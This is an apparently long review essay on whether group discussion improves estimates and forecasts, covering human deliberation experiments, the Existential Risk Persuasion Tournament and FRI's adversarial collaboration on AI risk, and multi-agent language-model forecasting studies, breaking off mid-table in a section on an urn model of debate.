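The kind of question may also have made the gain in Buenos Aires unusually large. As with the Swiss-Italian border question in Zurich, a few huge guesses can pull an ordinary average far from the truth, and a group is likely to reject them. The researchers removed the most extreme guesses, but this effect may still have given discussion an advantage it wouldn't have with probabilities.

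Forecasting differs from answering general knowledge questions because nobody in the group can know the answer. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page have argued that people should share and combine numbers when making predictions, and exchange reasons only when solving problems. *Democratic forecast* (2022), by Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues, found that small groups predicted real events better than individuals and crowds did. This is evidence against a strict division between the two tasks, but it doesn't show whether the groups improved by weighing arguments or by working out whom to trust.

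### Arguments or confidence?

A group can forecast more accurately than the average of its members' forecasts by listening more to members who know more, even if no one understands the arguments. But if the person who is furthest off sounds the most certain, the group's forecast can be less accurate than that average.

Navajas and colleagues tested whether simple rules for weighting members' estimates could explain their results. They calculated the answer each group would have given by weighting members by their stated confidence, following the most confident member, or giving more weight to members who later changed their minds least. They also tried the average, the median and two other methods that reduce the influence of extreme estimates. The groups' actual answers were significantly more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules.

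This is evidence against simple weighting, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms. People wrote down their confidence before the discussion. Someone who put 5 out of 10 may have become much more certain after hearing the others' guesses, or may have sounded more knowledgeable than the rating implied. A formula based on the first ratings would miss both.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how their groups had reached agreement. The students gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded more confident during the debate came second, at about 6.4, while following those who had reported more confidence at the start averaged about 4.9. By the students' own account, then, both arguments and confidence mattered, but they may have overstated how much they reasoned together, since people may prefer to think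 they did and a group of five with one minute has only 12 seconds per person.

In *Wise Teamwork* (2021), Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock studied when discussion helps groups. They had groups make numerical estimates and measured whether the more accurate members were also the more confident ones before they talked. Groups in which confidence matched accuracy were more likely to benefit from discussion, while groups with a poor match ended up less accurate. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Silver and Mellers stressed that who is in a group matters, because crowds can become very confident without good reason.

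Their finding suggests that confidence strongly influences a group's answer, since a group that judged arguments purely on their merits should depend less on who felt sure at the start. But arguments could also matter. A member who knows the answer and is confident will probably explain it, while one who knows but feels unsure may keep quiet, so the group would benefit from a good argument only when someone was confident enough to make it.

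A direct test would show members of some groups only each other's estimates and confidence ratings, and show members of other groups the reasons as well, with equal time for both. It would also help to measure how often groups settle on an answer outside the range of their members' first estimates, since a new argument can produce such an answer but weighting the estimates cannot. Navajas and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups reached such answers, including on problems that no member had solved alone.

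## When forecasters read opposing arguments and barely move

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project usually found out within months whether they had been right. From June to October 2022, FRI, the institute behind ForecastBench, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on questions that nobody can settle for decades, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It paid superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change to persuade one another. By the end, the experts still thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

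### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI gives these two numbers the wrong way round, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering a single question.) Everyone answered the questions about extinction and other catastrophes. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on matters such as spending on AI. There were four stages:

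1. Each person forecast alone and wrote a rationale.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised after discussion.
3. FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, whose members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last revisions.

FRI could reward forecasters for accuracy against actual outcomes only on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other superforecasters and experts will forecast, and score better the closer they get. FRI also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

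Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the results in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. These are the median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |

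The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8, and the ratio is what matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm a catastrophe would do. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell by half. The superforecasters' median also fell, by a quarter, so they didn't move towards the experts. Karger was wary of attributing the experts' drop to persuasion, since growing public attention to AI safety during the tournament may have reassured them. The change was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which teammates' forecasts are not.

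The experts were not simply gloomier about everything. On extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Superforecasters and AI experts can keep disagreeing without being irrational, because they started with different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people must end up with the same probability if they start with identical beliefs, know each other's current probabilities, and know that they all know them. Without identical starting beliefs, new evidence can even drive people apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%. Both accept that a new finding is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' rule,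 the sceptic moves to 0.3% and the expert to 43%. The same finding has widened the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

Their starting points differed partly because they chose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they treated as comparable. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. Sceptics also recalled technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted. The agreement on asteroids fits this explanation well, because everyone can draw the same reference class from the historical record.

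Distrust also played a part. Karger recalled unproductive arguments in which an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. McCluskey, who met only a fraction of the participants, noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt as well informed about AI risk as the experts were. Superforecasters who felt that way had little reason to defer to the experts. Some AI experts are also unfamiliar with the arguments about AI's dangers. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

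Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants barely moved because they looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by an outcome. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings are some evidence for the explanation, but someone who honestly expects the danger to arrive late would also give extreme forecasts only for distant dates. The overestimates could come from spending time with other worried people.

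Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback and a lack of good short-term indicators made existential risk a hard subject for forecasting tournaments. The results supported this warning. FRI compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median forecasts on short-term questions were similar, so near-term events could do little to show which group was right.

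Fatigue is the most ordinary explanation. According to McCluskey, the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, although discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Other teams' write-ups rarely contained anything important that McCluskey's team had missed. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but there were 59 questions, so any one disagreement may have received an hour or less. The final medians for AI extinction came from 88 superforecasters and fewer than 30 AI experts, and McCluskey suspects that the experts felt mild pressure from being outnumbered.

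Reciprocal scoring is a weaker explanation for why forecasters barely moved. McCluskey worried that it encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. If so, it should have pulled the two groups together, but they stayed apart. By Hadshar's account, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's separately, so they could score well without abandoning an unpopular view.

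The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts (only five people) it was 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the sceptics more. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had talked to one another for years, so their advantage seems to reflect familiarity with one another more than skill at predicting events.

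Some of the disagreement may come from how people handle small probabilities rather than from their views on AI. FRI also asked members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. After FRI showed the same people a list of known, unlikely events with their probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw, a clear case of anchoring. When Karger described this in 2024, FRI had not yet tried it on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are presumably steadier with small numbers, but it would be unwise to read much into the exact ratio between 0.38% and 3%.

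### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) next project came close to directly testing whether people had failed to agree because they had engaged too little. In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The only subject this time was the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse of civilization) by 2100. FRI described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version.

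FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

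The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. FRI had also picked people for their strong views, and such people often give slightly milder answers when asked again. Lack of time and attention therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement, even if it added to it in the larger tournament. Karger questioned whether 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and saw no evidence that it would.

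The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For each candidate question, a forecaster gives their current estimate of the risk, the probability that the answer will be yes, and their estimate of the risk if it is. Their estimate after a no can be calculated from these three numbers. In an example from the documentation of the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15%. Eve's estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value as a crux for Eve.

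To see how far a question might bring two people together, one compares their gap today with the average gap they would have after learning the answer:

expected closing = gap now − [q × gap after yes + (1 − q) × gap after no]

where q is the probability of a yes. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a concerned participant gives it a 40% chance and would move from 25% to 34% after a yes and to 19% after a no. The gap is now 24.9 points. It would be 33 after a yes and about 18.9 after a no.

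The result depends on whose q is used. With the sceptic's 1%, the gap should close by almost six points, nearly all of it because the concerned participant's estimate falls. With the concerned participant's 40%, it should close by less than half a point, because the sceptic's estimate rises slightly. Each expects the other to move, because anyone whose probabilities are consistent expects no change, on average, in their own estimate. If they expected it to be higher next year, they should raise it today.

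For the median pair of participants in the real project, the gap was 22.7 points, and one of the best questions would narrow it by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Karger was sad not to find better ones. Sceptics may still be open to changing their minds, despite this small figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 1% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 10%, so even an open-minded sceptic must regard strongly persuasive evidence as unlikely to appear. FRI similarly argues that if a single question could settle much of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

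The participants learned where they agreed and disagreed, which was more interesting than how far their forecasts moved. Both sides expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to at least one severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years. They agreed partly because this category was broader than existential catastrophe and included large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

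The two groups also disagreed about what counts as a reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, but would respond to a demonstration of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. FRI judged that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that they didn't simply misunderstand each other. But one reader of the report pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first item on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

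For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable for people to be swayed by peers whose judgment they trust, but then an argument from the other side may have to convince a whole community before anyone in it changes their mind.

Scientists in adversarial collaborations respond somewhat similarly. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% called it complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. They also usually had new experiments to look at, whereas forecasters who disagree about the year 2100 can't run experiments on it.

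### How the first questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 in all, evidently treating the different dates within a question separately.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

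On AI, both groups were much too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of AI models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
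| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

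None of this shows who is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Would agreement have been better?

If the experts had adopted the forecasts of the superforecasters, who were the majority, their average log loss on the four AI outcomes would have risen from 1.55 to 2.60. These scores can be calculated from the table because log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened. If the two groups had met halfway, both would have scored 1.94, which is worse for the experts and better for the superforecasters. But simply averaging the two groups' forecasts would have produced the same halfway forecast.

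The experts were right to hold to their forecasts on these AI questions, and the superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved toward them. The reverse was true for hydrogen and carbon capture. Always deferring to either group would therefore have helped in one field and hurt in the other. The four AI outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

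In the one reported case of experts giving way on a short-term AI question, they probably lowered their forecast too far. According to McCluskey, experts cut their forecast of the computing cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages. For 2024, the final forecasts were about $65 million from experts and $35 million from superforecasters, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the actual cost passed the tournament's forecast for that year early. The shift may reflect the views of very few people, though, since only two AI experts answered a closely related optional question, and Karger considered the data on short-term questions too thin to measure convergence.

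Individual forecasters did learn from one another, though group medians can hide this. One expert, commenting on McCluskey's account, remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't considered and clarifying what the questions meant. McCluskey had put extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01%, until a rival suggested that an alien invasion would count. FRI confirmed that it would, and McCluskey raised the estimate 200-fold, to 2%.

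The participants' continued disagreement also did no obvious harm to their combined forecast. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, and taking a median doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. But the median couldn't correct an error that both groups shared. On the Olympiad question, every compromise between the groups' forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% was a bad forecast. To do well, both groups would have had to raise their forecasts above 8.6%, and they didn't do so after four months of exchanging reasons.

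Superforecasters have since come to expect AI to be more important. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on a later FRI panel whose participants repeatedly forecast how important a technology AI will be. At first, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" the likeliest level. By the eighth round they most often chose "technology of the century", and their views had shifted more than the experts' had. The panel did not test persuasion, but by then the superforecasters had several more years of AI progress to look at, the kind of evidence the sceptics of 2023 had said they would respond to.

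## When AI models read each other's forecasts and reasons

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate, in which several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority's answer becomes the group's answer, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes. Debate improved answers to maths and logic problems, where a reader can check each step of an argument, but nobody can check a forecast of next month's unemployment figures that way.

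### Three leading models on 202 questions

Schneider and Schramm tested whether reading one another's work also helps models forecast. Their December 2025 paper used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of the time. A mixed group had one copy of each model, and a same-model group had three copies of one model. The mixed groups answered all 202 questions, while each model's same-model groups answered about a third of them.

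The researchers also varied the information the models received. They had Gemini summarize comments from Metaculus and divide the facts into three packages that didn't overlap. For a question about whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week, one package gave recent national figures, another covered job cuts and weak hiring, and the third listed the states with the biggest changes. With shared information, every model received all three packages, while with split information each received a different one, so a rival's rationale could contain facts that the model reading it didn't have.

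These are the average log losses of the groups' median forecasts:

| Group | Information | First forecasts | Revised forecasts | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same-model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same-model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the mixed groups with shared information improved significantly, and even that result is not significant after correcting for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. With Brier scores, the p-value is 0.014, also just above this threshold. The improvement was small. Log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which corresponds to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

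Mixing the models helped at least as much as letting them read each other's reasoning. Before any exchange, the mixed groups' medians scored better than the same-model groups' medians, by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with split information. This fits Aitchison and colleagues' finding that the strongest teams combine accurate models whose errors differ.

Schneider and Schramm had expected a larger gain when each model held different facts, but the gain was about the same. The packages may not have been useful, since models that received all three did not forecast significantly better than models that received none. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether models pick up useful facts from each other's rationales.

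### How strong is the contrast between mixed and same-model groups?

Schneider and Schramm didn't directly test whether reading helped mixed groups more than same-model groups. With shared information, the change in log loss differed by 0.040 between the two kinds of group. If the two sets of results are independent, their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.016, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. With split information, the difference was 0.030 and the standard error about 0.027, so chance could easily explain the difference.

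Much of the contrast comes from Gemini, whose copies got worse by about 0.05 after reading each other, whether they had shared or split information. GPT-5 and Claude each changed by less than 0.02 in both cases, and three of those four changes were improvements. None of the changes for individual models was significant, so it is too early to conclude that reading copies of itself harms a model.

No condition had models take a second look on their own, but the same-model groups partly make up for this. They had the same second attempt as the mixed groups and the same instruction to review their reasoning critically, yet they didn't improve. A second look therefore probably doesn't explain the mixed groups' gain, although reading near-identical rationales could have done some harm that hid the benefit of a second look. The gain could still have come from the rivals' probabilities alone, because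 no condition showed models those probabilities without the reasons.

The models may also have become more confident. The calibration curves showed no clear change, but the spread of log losses across questions grew in all four conditions. That would happen if forecasts moved away from 50%, because log loss would then be lower when the models were right and higher when they were wrong.

### Discussion among three small models

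In September 2026, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reported experiments in which models talked to each other. They adapted the method of the Buenos Aires experiment, in which groups of five people agreed on answers to general-knowledge questions. Their mixed groups contained three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three then had up to ten rounds in a simulated chat room to agree on an answer. They didn't see one another's first answers or justifications unless a model shared its own in the chat.

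In Study 1, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. Twelve groups discussed each photograph. The average of a group's three first estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 2.5 for the number the group agreed on. Each model then gave another private estimate. On every photograph, these estimates were on average at least as accurate as the agreed numbers.

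This study also had a numbers-only condition, in which each model saw the other two models' first estimates and then revised its own. Estimates improved both in this condition and with discussion. Discussion improved them more, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0014) but modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The test treated 167 groups as independent even though there were only 14 photographs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

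Some of the chat room's advantage may have come from exchanging numbers repeatedly rather than from reading reasons. Models in the chat room could respond to each other for several rounds, while those in the numbers-only condition revised once. The researchers also told the models to aim for messages of about seven words, which leaves little room for an argument.

Extra rounds alone don't seem to explain why mixed groups improved, because same-model groups could talk for just as long and gained nothing. For each of the three models, the data were four to six times as likely if discussion among copies had no effect as under the researchers' alternative assumption that it had some effect. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that when models rated 20 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, mixed groups came closer to the conference's decisions after discussion, but same-model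 groups did not improve significantly.

### Forecasting the World Cup

In Study 4, the researchers asked the models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet: who would finish first in each of the 12 groups of the 2026 football World Cup, and who would win each of the 32 knockout matches. The models had no access to news, and their training data ended between May 2024 and July 2025. For each event, the researchers collected 12 separate forecasts and four forecasts from mixed groups. They scored the probability each forecast gave to the team that Polymarket's prices favoured.

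The average of the groups' forecasts was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The paper also gives p-values as small as 10⁻⁸¹, but those come from comparing thousands of random samples drawn from the same forecasts, so they provide almost no evidence about whether discussion would help on new events.

The published probabilities give these Brier scores:

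| Questions | Favourites that won | Separate forecasts | After discussion | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group winners | 11 of 12 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Knockout matches | 24 of 32 | 0.184 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| All events | 35 of 44 | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.165 |

About 70% of the total gain came from the 12 questions about group winners. On the knockout matches, discussion improved the score by only 0.003.

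Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues describe the groups as on a par with the market. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.26), but the market's lead of 0.011 was larger than the 0.008 gain from discussion. With only 44 events, the safer conclusion is that the test couldn't distinguish the two. It is still impressive that small models with no recent news came so close.

### Would sharper forecasts have done as well?

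The models' separate forecasts were too cautious. On average, they gave the favourites a 63% chance of winning, but the favourites won 80% of the time. Raising the favourites' chances by almost any amount would therefore have improved the score, even if the models had learned nothing about football.

The push needn't have been large. Adding 2.6 percentage points to the average separate forecast for every favourite would have matched the score after discussion. Extremizing those averages with a power of about 1.3 would also have matched it, and doesn't require knowing which team the market favoured. Both figures were calculated from the results, so nobody could have known the exact adjustment beforehand.

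Greater confidence could therefore explain the size of the gain, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Discussion raised the favourites' forecast chances by 1.1 points on average, and an equal rise for every favourite would have produced a little under half of the gain. The rest came from raising the 35 favourites that won by more (1.4 points on average) than the nine that lost (0.1 points). This suggests that the forecasts became slightly better at distinguishing winners from losers, although nine losing favourites are too few to be sure.

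The answer format could also have made the models more confident. At first, each model divided 100 points among all the teams in an event. In the discussion, the group had to name one winner and agree on its probability, and choosing one team may encourage higher numbers. The World Cup study can't rule this out because it didn't test models that saw only each other's numbers or that reconsidered their forecasts without discussion.

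### When the best model does better alone

Gemini alone beat the mixed groups at forecasting the World Cup (p = 0.0095) and at counting disks. Claude alone beat them at rating papers.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that discussion is still useful because people can't know in advance which model will be best. That is a good argument for unfamiliar kinds of questions, but it is less convincing when someone has records of how the models did on similar questions, since they could use the best model or give it more weight. Schneider and Schramm's experiment can't show whether the best model alone would have beaten their mixed groups, because each model's copies answered a different third of the questions.

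The researchers deliberately chose small models, partly because the original human experiments tested ordinary people rather than experts. They acknowledge that the benefit may not extend to the strongest models.

### More evidence on copies of one model

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tested several ways of combining copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions. The copies could see each market's price history but couldn't search the web. In one condition, three copies forecast separately and the researchers averaged their forecasts. In another, three copies debated for two rounds. In a third, the copies kept revising until their forecasts were within five percentage points of each other or three rounds had passed.

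Averaging the separate forecasts gave the best Brier score, 0.159, compared with 0.170 for debate and 0.181 for pushing the copies to agree. Debate left miscalibration at 0.020 but lowered discrimination from 0.110 to 0.100, so the copies became worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Pushing them to agree worsened miscalibration to 0.026 and discrimination to 0.094. One would expect these results from herding, but the calibration and discrimination figures are rough because each probability group had only about ten questions.

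None of these differences is statistically significant. The comparison between averaging and pushing for agreement had a p-value of 0.082 before any correction for multiple tests. The researchers estimate they would need roughly 400 to 500 questions to confirm a difference of that size, and about 2,000 or more to confirm the difference between averaging and debate. Debate also cost more than twice as much, at $0.23 per question compared with $0.10, so it would need to be noticeably more accurate to be worth using. The market price beat all three methods, with a score of 0.152.

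Copies of a model can also converge when they see only numbers. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed news from January to March 2026 day by day to AI agents, which updated their forecasts on 330 questions as they went. In a small test, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the average of their current forecasts but not the reasons behind them. Their forecasts grew more alike over the simulated weeks, while those of copies running separately moved further apart. The two groups were about equally accurate.

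The copies converged even though the researchers scored each one relative to the others, which was supposed to encourage distinctive forecasts. Subtracting the others' score from a forecaster's own gives it little reason to be different, because its best strategy is still to submit its honest forecast. A copy with no special information could reasonably move towards the average, so the convergence need not be herding.

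A further FutureSim test gives stronger evidence of anchoring. Goel and colleagues started five models with the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. The models could search the news, and as questions resolved they could see that these forecasts were scoring badly. Yet none of them finished with a score as good as making no forecasts would have earned, although stronger models had beaten that score when they started with their own forecasts. Some of the poor performance may be due to neglect rather than anchoring, because the models chose which questions to revisit. Only 46 of the 330 questions were revised by all five models.

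Conversation can also improve a score just by making overconfident models less certain. In *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), groups of 20 copies of small, older models discussed 483 questions from Manifold. Alone, the models had Brier scores between 0.28 and 0.45, all worse than answering 50% every time. Conversation improved Qwen-7B the most, from 0.45 to 0.32. But after the researchers used a formula to move forecasts towards 50%, by the best amount for each method, forecasts made with and without conversation scored nearly the same.

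The best correction for Qwen-7B's original forecasts moved them 97% of the way to 50%, so they contained almost no useful information, and the experiment is a poor guide to stronger models. Conversation made these overconfident models less certain and the cautious World Cup models more certain, and both changes happened to improve the score.

A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also concludes that deliberation helps mixed groups but not same-model groups. It points out that Schneider and Schramm didn't measure whether the models in their mixed groups made different errors. Copies of the same model may repeat one another's mistakes, and *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving each of three agents different documents.

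### When one model reads all the forecasts

A forecasting system can have one model read all the forecasts and give a final answer, instead of having every model revise its own. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster* with ten forecasts per question, each from an agent that had done its own research. On ForecastBench questions, the plain average of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140. When a model read all ten with their reasoning and produced its own forecast, the score was slightly worse, at 0.1168. When the model had to pick the best of the ten, it scored 0.1191, about the same as choosing one at random.

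According to Alur and colleagues, the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. A reader persuaded by an outlier's rationale may move far from the average. The outlier is sometimes right, but on these questions the plain average was more accurate than the model's judgment.

The researchers then had the model look instead for disagreements among the ten rationales, such as conflicting claims about how often similar events had happened, and search for facts that could settle them. The system replaced the plain average with the model's new forecast only when the model reported high confidence in the change. This improved the score to 0.1125, only 0.0015 better than the average. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the searches and how much from ignoring less confident changes. Still, the result fits RAND's finding that relevant facts helped people.

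Whether messages help may also depend on what the models stand to gain. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave AI agents different private clues and had them trade in a prediction market. As Galanis's theory had predicted, letting the agents message each other did not make the market more accurate. Traders can profit from information that others lack, so they have less reason to share it than models that are trying to agree on a forecast.

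### The experiments side by side

In this table, lower log losses and Brier scores are better. Several of the differences are small enough to be chance.

| Experiment | Design | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Schramm, 202 questions | Mixed groups read forecasts and rationales | Median of first forecasts | Log loss 0.022 lower (split information) and 0.020 lower (shared) |
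| Schneider and Schramm, 202 questions | Same-model groups did the same | Median of first forecasts | Log loss 0.008 higher (split) and 0.020 higher (shared) |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 14 photographs | Mixed groups discussed estimates | Average of first estimates | Typical error fell from a factor of 2.8 to 2.5 |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 14 photographs | Mixed groups discussed estimates | Numbers-only feedback | Discussion more accurate |
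| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 14 photographs | Same-model groups discussed estimates | Average of first estimates | No gain |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, 44 World Cup events | Mixed groups discussed forecasts | Average of separate forecasts | Brier score 0.008 lower |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 100 questions | Three copies debated | Average of separate forecasts | Brier score 0.011 higher |
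| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 100 questions | Three copies revised towards agreement | Average of separate forecasts | Brier score 0.022 higher |
| Goel and colleagues, 330 questions | Three copies saw only their average forecast | Copies running separately | Similar accuracy |
| *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting*, 483 questions | Twenty copies held conversations | No conversation, with both sets of forecasts pulled towards 50% | Nearly the same Brier score |
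| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | One model read ten forecasts and rationales | Plain average of the ten | Brier score 0.003 higher |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | One model also searched for facts to settle disagreements | Plain average of the ten | Brier score 0.0015 lower |

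## Why copies of one model agree on the same error, and what splitting the evidence does

In most of the experiments so far, copies of one AI model gained little or nothing from reading each other, while mixed groups sometimes improved. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Debate or Vote*. They prove that, in a simplified version of debate, reading each other's answers does not make copies more likely to be right on average.

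### Debate as drawing balls from an urn

The proof models each copy as having an urn of balls, each labelled with a possible answer. To answer a question, the copy draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then looks at all the copies' answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one. The share of balls with the right label represents the copy's belief in the right answer. The basic version of the proof assumes that all copies start with identical urns, that each copy sees every answer, and that a wrong answer adds as many balls as a right one.

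Suppose five copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which is a belief of 60%. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. Each urn then gains three right balls and two wrong ones, leaving six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. Luck can move the belief either way:

| Copies that answer correctly | Chance | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
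|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
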